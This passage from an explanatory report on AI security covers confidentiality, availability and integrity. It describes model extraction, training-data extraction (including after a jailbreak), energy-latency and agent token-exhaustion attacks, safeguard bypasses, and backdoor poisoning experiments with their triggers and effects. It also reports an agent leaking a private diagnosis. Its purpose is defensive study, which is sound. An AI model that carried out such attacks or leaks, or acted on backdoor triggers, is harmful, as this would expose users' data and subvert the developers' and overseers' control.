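The need is not unique to AI, however, since accountants kept audit trails long before computers. Arora and Hastings also expect accountability to support explainability, trustworthiness and transparency, which makes it harder to say when a system has enough accountability. They checked their framework by matching its seven layers of controls to the tactics in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. This shows which control is meant to address each tactic but does not test whether the controls work.

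Kim and colleagues support a different addition, contextual security, which they credit to earlier studies. It requires that everything that influences an agent fit the task its user intended. It extends contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, from what an agent discloses to what it does.

For example, a receptionist asks an agent to move a patient's appointment. While searching for the booking, the agent reads an email in which a colleague asks someone to cancel Friday's clinic. The email is authentic and unaltered, and the agent has permission to read it. The agent still should not cancel the clinic, because the receptionist asked it only to move one appointment. Checking who wrote the email and whether it had been altered would not prevent the agent from wrongly cancelling the clinic.

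But contextual security overlaps with integrity as Kim and colleagues define it, since their definition already includes protecting agents from manipulation by malicious instructions. Contextual security adds a comparison with the user's intention, which is the hardest part to put into practice. If the receptionist had asked the agent to "sort out Friday", cancelling the clinic might have been right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended requests make the proper context difficult to define. They also cite a paper which found that much of the work using contextual integrity oversimplifies the theory.

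*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) argues that the triad is still the most meaningful way to describe both the safety and the security of AI. The paper combines the three properties in a single "security game", a method from cryptography. The designer specifies what an attacker may do, such as inspect the model, add training data or insert text into a prompt. The designer also sets a condition that every acceptable result must satisfy, and the attacker wins by producing a result that violates it. A system is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

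The condition φ can have several parts. For example, φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ is true only if a result is both helpful (φ₁) and harmless (φ₂). A designer could presumably add a third part, φ₃, that requires a record of who approved each action. This would include accountability without adding a fourth property to the triad.

The game specifies exactly what a proof of security would have to show, but φ is still hard to write. Villa and colleagues concede that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system. In their example, a user asks when the next meeting is and the AI replies that it is after the current one, which is correct but useless.

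A longer list of properties is probably worth having if each addition prompts a check engineers would otherwise forget. Accountability meets this test, because an agent can do the right thing without leaving a record of who authorized it. Contextual security also meets it if "integrity" means only that data is authentic and unaltered. If integrity already includes following the right person's instructions, contextual security is better understood as a more precise version of integrity.

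### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) does not organize its requirements around the triad. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide which emergency patients to treat first, to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. It then lists the attacks that their protections must address where appropriate:

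- data poisoning
- model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a ready-made component used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err, also called adversarial examples or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The first three would usually count as integrity attacks, although poisoning can also make a model useless. The list does not mention availability, but another part of the article says that backup or fail-safe plans may help make a system robust. The list also omits prompt injection, which probably falls under inputs designed to make a model err, since the model wrongly processes a third party's text as an instruction.

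Unlike the NIST classification, Article 15 also covers failures that no attacker caused. A system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and its instructions for use must state how accurate it is. An X-ray model that misses tumours because of poor training could therefore break the law even if nobody had tampered with it. These requirements are close to Schneier's broad meaning of integrity, although the article uses the terms accuracy and robustness.

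These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other European safety laws cover.

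## Keeping models, training data and users' information confidential

The "confidentiality attacks" listed in Europe's AI Act can expose four different kinds of secret:

- **Model weights.** Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's permission.
- **Training data.** This may include patients' records, private messages or books that other people own.
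- **The developer's methods.** Source code, unpublished research and training recipes can help a rival build a similar model.
- **Information from users and connected systems.** This includes the questions people type and any emails, files or databases that an agent can read.

A thief who copies a hospital's X-ray model may also get traces of the X-rays used to train it, because a model's weights can retain details of its training data. The copy does not include the hospital's current X-rays.

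### Why a model is not like an encrypted file

Unlike an archive of old hospital records, which can stay encrypted until someone needs to read it, a model in use needs its weights for every token it produces. The weights therefore normally sit in the computer's memory in readable form, along with the user's question. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that a cloud company with control of the underlying software can read both, whatever protections the customer's own application adds.

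Cryptographers can compute on data without decrypting it, but Forough and colleagues estimate that this takes 100 to 10,000 times as long. A reply that now takes 5 seconds would take between 8 minutes and 14 hours.

Even if this kind of encryption worked perfectly and without overhead, it would not hide the answers. An answer is useful because it depends on the weights and on the data the model has processed, so it reveals something about them. One answer about one X-ray reveals very little, but someone who can ask a million questions and compare the answers may learn a lot more.

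### What answers reveal about data and weights

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a model was trained on a particular record. Models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than similar text that wasn't in it, and an attacker looks for that difference. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with HIV, confirming that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

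Membership inference attacks are fairly weak against large language models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) tested one of the strongest known versions on models with up to a billion weights. The score is how often the attack ranked a random training example above a random example from outside the training data, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. The attack stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions. Its results for individual examples were also unstable, which makes it a poor way to prove anything about one person.

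In training-data extraction, the attacker gets the model to reproduce its training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, gave commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 per cent after a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 stopped at 4 per cent. These figures probably overstate the danger to an ordinary patient, because a famous novel appears many times in training data and models memorize repeated text much more readily. They do show that text can remain memorized in a model that refuses to reproduce it.

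Model extraction targets the weights or the abilities they produce. Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. That layer turns a list of *h* internal numbers, *x*, into a score for every token in the vocabulary, using a fixed table of weights *W*:

*z* = *Wx*

The list of scores *z* may have 100,000 entries, but it is always a combination of the *h* columns of *W*. At most *h* replies can therefore be linearly independent, so an attacker who collects enough of them can find *h* by counting the independent ones. This gave 1,024 for one model and 2,048 for the other. Further algebra recovers *W*, up to a change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google then restricted the details their services returned. The attack did not recover the other layers, which hold most of a large model's weights.

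A rival may not need a model's weights if it can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and its figures indicate the scale of their effort but don't measure how much they gained.

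Catching this kind of copying can reduce users' privacy. *“Trust Us” Is Not a Control Surface*, a hostile critique of Anthropic, complains that the company justified retaining and scanning every conversation with one of its models partly as a way to stop distillation. Some customers will not accept retention, and in September 2026 Anthropic introduced an option for businesses that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining data, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*.

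### Secrets that an agent can give away

EchoLeak depended on instructions hidden in an email, but an agent can also leak secrets in response to ordinary requests. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) imagine a woman who wants her ex-husband's mental health diagnosis from an agent that has access to it. She invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, and it writes the details there even though she never asked for the diagnosis.

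The agent's defence was a prompt that told the model to check identity and consent whenever it received a request for information. The model did not treat the shared document as such a request, so it never ran the checks. Three attacks that exploited this weakness exposed 43.8 to 75.6 per cent of the private items, while the attacks the prompt's designers had found exposed 1.9 to 3.0 per cent.

Shim and colleagues then put the enforcement in separate software that labels private data and inspects everything the agent tries to write or share. Leakage fell to between 0 and 3.3 per cent across their tests. The agent still completed 72.4 per cent of its legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent under the best of the other defences. The software uses a language model to judge whether a proposed message reveals a protected record, but the attacker does not converse with that model.

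### Access control and its weak points

The main way to protect a model's weights is to limit access to very few people and programs. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, identifies 38 ways to gain access to weights. Many, such as bribing an employee, have little to do with AI.

Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model (8 × 10¹² bits) in a little over two hours at a gigabit per second. At a megabit per second, it would take about three months, which gives staff a much better chance of noticing. The limit must still allow the traffic that paying users need, and it doesn't prevent someone from stealing a disk that holds the weights.

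### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a trained model can reveal about any one record in its training data. Let *M* be a training method that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of data that differ in one record. The method is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

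The inequality limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing a patient's record can change a probability by a factor of at most about 1.1. With ε = 8, the limit is almost 3,000, which is a very weak guarantee.

This also limits membership inference. An attacker who starts out 50 per cent sure that a record was in the data can never become more than e^ε / (1 + e^ε) sure. That limit is 52.5 per cent for ε = 0.1, 73 per cent for ε = 1 and 99.97 per cent for ε = 8. It holds no matter how clever the attacker is or how many questions they ask.

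Engineers usually train a model with differential privacy by capping each example's influence on each training step and then adding random noise, which makes the model less accurate. Google's VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights released in September 2025, limits privacy loss (ε) to at most 2, with a tiny allowance for exceptions. Google found no sign in its tests that the model had memorized its training text, but it performed only about as well as models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier.

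The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. In VaultGemma, a record is a stretch of 1,024 tokens, so a secret that appears in many different documents gets weaker protection. Differential privacy in training does not protect the weights from theft, nor does it protect a document that a user attaches later.

### Hardware-isolated computing

Some processors can keep a program's memory encrypted and decrypt it only inside the chip, so an administrator who inspects the memory sees only scrambled data. Before sending any secrets, the owner of the weights can ask for proof of which code is running. The chip signs a fingerprint of it, and the owner releases the decryption key only if the signature is genuine and the fingerprint matches the expected program. Forough and colleagues describe six such platforms, including one from Nvidia that extends the protection to the graphics chips that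 run most large models.

Confidential computing helps protect data from cloud administrators who might look at it, with far less overhead than computing on encrypted data. In a 2025 industry survey, 18 per cent of organizations used the technology in production and 57 per cent were testing it.

The fingerprint identifies the running program but doesn't show whether it is safe. If the approved program contains an agent that will write a diagnosis into a shared document, the hardware will protect the agent while it does so. An agent's tools and stored memories may also lie outside the protected area. The hardware can fail too. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD machines with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a cloud company's staff have.

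### The break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to get into OpenAI through its help forum. They combined a flaw in the forum's software with another in OpenAI's sign-on system to take over employees' accounts, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). One account had access to OpenAI's private source code. The researchers proved this by proposing a harmless change, without reading the code, and then stopped. OpenAI paid them $6,500.

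They targeted the developer's methods through an account with legitimate access. The same access could also threaten integrity, since an attacker could have proposed a harmful change instead.

The security start-up Cathedral announced a similar intrusion at Anthropic on 26 October. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had founded Cathedral months earlier. Cathedral said its AI agents took less than 12 hours to get in through other companies' business software (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. In a draft report, Cathedral called the intrusion a warning to American companies that ordinary office software could endanger even the most advanced of them.

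Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These held some business contacts and basic user account records, but Anthropic said nobody had reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which draws on the *Washington Post*, also reports Anthropic saying that Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into the company's own software and failed.

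The two companies still disagree about how the test was conducted and how much it matters. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Both had money at stake, because Cathedral sells security tools to the government and Anthropic was less than a month from listing its shares. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the draft for the *Post*, thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

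The most sensitive confirmed loss was probably the messages about advanced models, which may reveal methods. Anthropic has also exposed some of its methods without being attacked, when it accidentally published part of the source code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, in March 2026, as Ghaffary and Anderson reported in *Anthropic accidentally exposes system behind Claude Code*.

There is much less public evidence that anyone has stolen weights. The clearest cases involve models that developers had already shared with selected outsiders. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving approved researchers its LLaMA model, somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. The lack of other cases is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft.

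### The case for putting confidentiality first

There is a good argument for putting the confidentiality of the most capable models' weights ahead of integrity, the property Schneier expects to lead. A developer that catches a criminal misusing its model can close the account, add a filter or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this to a stolen copy. The thief can retrain the copy to stop refusing requests, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost, and pass it on. Meta sent takedown notices after the LLaMA leak, but copies kept circulating. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) raised the same concern about developers who publish weights deliberately.

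Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to improve its defences against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). An earlier version of its safety policy went further and committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, including protection of the weights. The February 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause, according to the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

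Many integrity failures are easier to repair than confidentiality failures. If somebody alters a hospital's X-ray model on Monday and the staff find out on Friday, they can restore Sunday's copy and check the week's X-rays again. But restoring a model does not undo actions based on its answers. A surgeon may already have operated on the wrong patient, and an agent's payment to a thief may be impossible to recover.

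The damage from a stolen model does not continue indefinitely either. Once an equally capable model is free to download, the stolen copy gives criminals little extra. Suppose this takes six months, the hospital takes five days to find its altered model, and both failures do harm at the same steady rate. The theft would then do about 36 times as much damage as the alteration. If nobody noticed the alteration for a year, it would do twice as much damage as the theft. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how quickly people detect tampering, as well as on what each model can do.

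Leaks of other information can also be irreversible. A patient can change a leaked password but not a leaked diagnosis. Keeping weights secret also depends on narrow integrity, since an intruder who can rewrite the access rules can let himself copy the weights. In its June 2026 proposals for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) put theft of weights and malicious changes to them in the same category of critical safety incident.

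The argument for keeping model weights confidential is strongest for the few laboratories whose models could do exceptional harm in the wrong hands. It matters much less to a hospital that rents such a model over the internet and never holds the weights. A developer that publishes its weights no longer has to keep them secret, but its users still need to know that their copy matches the one it released.

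## Keeping AI systems available

A hospital that rents a model over the internet relies on another company to keep the model running, though it has no weights to guard. Many of the risks are the same as for ordinary websites, such as failed servers and floods of traffic. Models add further risks because one request can need far more computation than another, and because a company or government can withdraw a model that still works.

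### Why a few requests can use most of the computation

A server does about the same work each time it sends a stored web page, but a language model makes a separate pass for every token it writes, so a reply of 2,000 tokens takes roughly 100 times as much computation to write as one of 20. The amount varies even more for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. They often spend far more computation on simple problems than they need, even when nobody is attacking them, according to research cited in *Chatter Attack* (2026).

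Suppose, with invented figures, that a service receives 1,000 requests an hour. Normally each uses one unit of computation. If 1 per cent of them use 100 units each, the total load as a multiple of the normal one is

0.99 + 1.00 = 1.99

The load has nearly doubled, although the number of requests is the same. Ten of the requests use slightly more computation than the other 990 combined. A provider already using more than about half its capacity could not keep up, and an engineer who watched only the number of requests would not notice the increase.

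An attacker can cause this deliberately with an energy-latency attack, by sending inputs designed to make a model use as much time and electricity as possible. Vassilev and colleagues note that, unlike poisoning, this requires only the ability to query the model. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) reports that "sponge examples", inputs that researchers described in 2021, increased energy use and delay in real translation services by up to 6,000 times. Later attacks make reasoning models work on a hard side problem or keep them from finishing their reasoning. An energy-latency attack may need only a few requests that look like ordinary questions, whereas the flood that took Yahoo down in 2000 needed many hijacked computers.

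### Agents that run up the bill

Agents make costs even harder to predict. Kim and colleagues explain that an agent can choose its steps during a task, while traditional software mostly follows steps a programmer wrote in advance. If a hospital's booking tool returns an error, an agent may retry for hours and keep getting the same error.

The cost of such a loop can grow faster than the number of steps, because the model usually has to process the whole history of the task at every step. If each step adds *k* tokens, the model reads this many tokens over *n* steps:

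*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *k* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads all the earlier text each time, it reads 55,000 tokens over 10 steps and about 5 million over 100. Ten times as many steps means about 92 times as much reading. Providers often store the results of processing earlier text and charge less for reusing them, which reduces the cost but does not eliminate it.

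*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) tests three attacks that exploit this. One adds 128 kilobytes of text, roughly 30,000 tokens, to the model's input after the agent uses a tool. Another pads the tools' output with a repeated sentence, and the third uses errors to trap the agent in a loop.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much computing power and memory a similar attack could use. Their attack, tested on six models and two standard sets of tasks, used a malicious tool to draw agents into long chains of calls. It pushed the output for a single query past 60,000 tokens, and multiplied token use by up to 658 and energy use by up to 561. It also filled more than 73 per cent of the graphics-chip memory that holds a model's working data, which leaves less room for other users' requests. At the highest energy figure, one such request in every thousand would raise a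 service's total energy use by 56 per cent (0.999 + 0.561 = 1.56).

Customers usually pay by the token, so the attack can use up a customer's budget before it overloads a data centre. A task that normally costs 2p would cost about £13 at the highest measured multiple. A hospital would lose access when it reached its spending cap, or get a very large bill if it had no cap.

### Outages at a few large providers

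The best-documented AI outages have had more ordinary causes. Late on 9 June 2025, a routine operating-system update disconnected many of the servers that run OpenAI's models from the network. At the peak, about 35 per cent of ChatGPT requests and about 25 per cent of requests from other companies' software failed. The worst period lasted from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. London time the next day.

A person who gets an error can ask again. An agent that needs 20 successful calls in a row, each with a 25 per cent chance of failure, would finish without an error only 0.3 per cent of the time (0.75²⁰). If it can try each call up to three times, its chance of finishing rises to 73 per cent, assuming failures are independent. But the retries would send the struggling service about 31 per cent more requests.

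When organizations depend on a few companies, one mistake can affect many of them at once. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at about the same time. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that single outages were common but that it was unusual for all three to be down together. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI also apologized to other organizations that use the centre's computers. Nobody has confirmed a common cause, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

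Customers often cannot see which suppliers their providers share. In another incident in 2026, a supplier's maintenance system worked on more network equipment than staff intended and disrupted traffic to one of OpenAI's regions. Suppose two AI providers are each down for 0.5 per cent of the year, or about 44 hours. If their failures are independent, both will be down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year. If both rely on a supplier that is down for 0.1 per cent of the year, they will be down at the same time for almost 9 hours.

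### The two models withdrawn in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check people's nationality in real time.

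The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day, though some American organizations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the administration's approach to advanced models a "de facto" licensing system.

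The models were unavailable to most users for more than 18 days. A service with 99.9 per cent uptime would take about 50 years to accumulate that much downtime. Nothing had broken, so extra servers would not have helped.

Availability concerns access for authorized users, so it is debatable whether foreign customers lost availability, because the government had withdrawn their authorization. American customers clearly did, since the order still allowed them to use the models but Anthropic could not tell them apart from everyone else.

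The withdrawal could have been much more disruptive. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so probably few organizations had built much around it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. But Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) pointed out that the withdrawal gave foreign customers a reason to avoid relying on American AI. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Such a process could give hospitals time to prepare, although a warning period would be risky if the model really were dangerous.

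### Limits on requests and running time

A rate limit caps how much each customer can use a service in a given period. In the invented example, a cap on requests would have helped little because the number of requests was normal. A cap on tokens or computing time would work better. The provider cannot know how long a reply will be before the model writes it, but it can deduct the maximum length from the customer's allowance and return the unused part afterwards.

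Limits can also cause outages. A configuration change at OpenAI once used up shared capacity, and the company's systems rejected valid requests to its coding agent, Codex, with a "too many requests" error. After the maintenance failure in 2026, the supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks caused a second wave of disruption.

Execution limits stop a task after a set number of steps, minutes, tokens or pounds. For an agent, the limit has to cover the whole task, because an attacker can get around a cap on the length of each reply by spreading the work over many short replies. An agent that stops halfway may still leave things worse than before. For example, it might cancel a patient's old appointment and stop before booking the new one, leaving the patient without an appointment. Clark and Wilson's well-formed transactions would help, because the booking software could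 make both changes together or neither.

Safety filters need limits too. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) cites studies of denial-of-service attacks on the filters that check what agents do. When a filter stops responding, the operator must either let actions through unchecked or halt the agent. For an agent that can change prescriptions, halting is usually safer.

### Fallback models and local copies

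A fallback model takes over when the main model is unavailable. During the June withdrawal, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) advised businesses to keep one ready and to plan as though Fable 5 would remain unavailable. Anthropic also uses a fallback within its own service when a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5. The system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

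A backup web server can hold the same pages as the original, but a fallback model usually has different weights, so the same prompt can produce a different answer, a different refusal or a tool call in the wrong format. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort referral letters and receives 100 urgent ones a day. If the main model wrongly marks 2 per cent of the urgent letters as routine and the fallback marks 6 per cent, four more urgent patients will wait too long each day the fallback is in use. A monitor that measures only uptime would not detect this, because every letter still gets an answer within seconds.

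The hospital therefore needs to test the fallback on its own letters before an outage. It might also limit the fallback's permissions, for example by letting it sort letters but requiring a nurse to confirm every "routine" label. An attacker could also overload the main model to force a switch to a fallback that is easier to fool, much as attackers once tricked browsers into accepting weak export keys.

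The same model can behave differently after it is restored. Before restoring Fable 5, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also flags harmless requests more often than before during ordinary programming. Some programmers who got Fable 5 back in July would therefore have received answers from Opus 4.8 to questions that Fable 5 had answered in June.

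A hospital can download a model whose developer has published the weights and run it on its own computers. The model will then keep working even if a provider has an outage or withdraws the hosted version, and the hospital can keep the same version for as long as it likes. Small models no longer need a data centre. In November 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) described running Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion weights, on a laptop. The weights take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Compressing them to 4 bits reduces this to 13.5 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality.

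But the hospital then has to keep its own machines running and secure, and a laptop-sized model will not perform as well as the best models. Customers cannot keep local copies of models such as Fable 5 because they never receive the weights.

### Ordinary engineering or a leading problem again

AI availability is arguably an ordinary engineering problem. Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022) observed in *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* that attacks on the availability of machine learning had received little attention, probably because the problem was so similar in conventional systems. OpenAI's outages support this view. They began with an update, network maintenance and a configuration change, and engineers have long known how to test such changes on a few machines first. Conventional systems also receive requests that take a lot of computation, such as a badly written database search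 that ties up a server.

The case for treating availability as a leading problem rests mostly on growing dependence on AI systems. Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counted days on which reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot exceeded ten times that service's median. It found 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. These figures probably exaggerate the decline in reliability, because Ookla used one median for the whole period. A service that gained many users would have more high-report days later even if it failed no more often. But as a service gains users, each failure also interrupts more people's work.

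AI can also make other systems less available. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported a week of failures in November 2026 at organizations including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator. Many seemed to come from routine updates, security fixes or other malfunctions. AI tools are finding more vulnerabilities, and the rush to fix them can introduce new faults.

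The engineering view better explains the causes of most outages, but it is too optimistic about the remedies. An AI provider can replicate its own model just as websites replicate their pages, but a customer who switches to another company's model cannot count on the same behaviour. How much this matters depends on the work. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters can wait a few hours for service to return, but waiting is not an option if the model sorts urgent referrals and the hospital no longer has enough staff to sort them by hand. A hospital could test how much it depends on a model by switching it off for an hour, with staff standing by, and seeing what work stops.

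## The integrity of training data and model weights

A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers no longer needs a provider to keep the model available, but it does have to trust the file. If somebody altered the weights after the developer released them, the hospital could find out by comparing its copy with the original. The comparison wouldn't reveal that somebody had corrupted the training data, because the original was trained on the same data.

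### How corruption reaches a running model

Developers build a large language model in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses the most data, mainly text from the public web. Post-training uses far fewer examples to teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. Developers then save the weights, which customers download or use over the internet.

An attacker can interfere at any of these stages. Anyone can publish a web page that a developer may later collect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27 per cent of one well-known training set. Contractors who write examples for post-training could include bad ones.

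Anyone can retrain a published model and offer the result as an improved copy. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, a label for models altered to stop refusing requests. Harabor, Ye and colleagues point out in *Ghost Hunt* that users cannot easily tell whether whoever altered a model also added something else.

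The damage from poisoning may appear only when the model is in use. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned model can lead a programming agent to run an attacker's code.

### The experiment with 250 documents

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

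Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, though some of the smaller models got half or double that. To create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. Each document contained some ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

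The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares these 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to poison 0.1 per cent of the data, the share an earlier study used.

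| Weights | Training tokens | Documents in 0.1% of the data | 250 documents as a share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 0.00016% |

If 250 documents are enough for an attack regardless of the training set's size, a larger set is no safer, and it may help the attacker by drawing on more websites where the documents could be. A larger set would be safer if attackers needed a fixed percentage of it, because few people could place 150,000 documents in one.

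The main experiment tested only a backdoor that made models produce gibberish, which is more of a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without post-training, so they did not learn whether a backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In smaller experiments on fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), they used a trigger that made a model answer harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

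However, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs is not always fixed. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack in which 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so its success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned.

### Backdoors that survive post-training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining could survive the rest of training. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token pretraining set, then used only clean data to turn the resulting models into agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program.

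When the trigger was text that could occur naturally in the victim's own file names, the largest agent, which had 4 billion weights, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The figure was 51.9 per cent for an agent with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1 per cent for one with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant, the figure for the largest agent was only 10.5 per cent.

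The attack counts as successful if any of 32 tries works, which makes it look more reliable than it is. A 92.7 per cent success rate is possible even if each try has, on average, only about an 8 per cent chance of working. But the attacker needs only one success, and an agent may encounter the trigger many times.

The attack also used far more poison than the gibberish experiment, about 100 million tokens compared with 420,000. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, and at 500,000 tokens the largest model still ran the attacker's command some of the time.

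### When clean data strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data made little difference to an attack, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which the attack needed clean data to work.

In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a small language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from the output of another model that started with the same weights. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. They then trained another fresh copy on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones that the original model had written for other users. This copy responded in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

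Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the number task with the name Michael, so training can link German to either one. It mostly links German to the task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. A simple statistical model describes this:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q*·*n*꜀))

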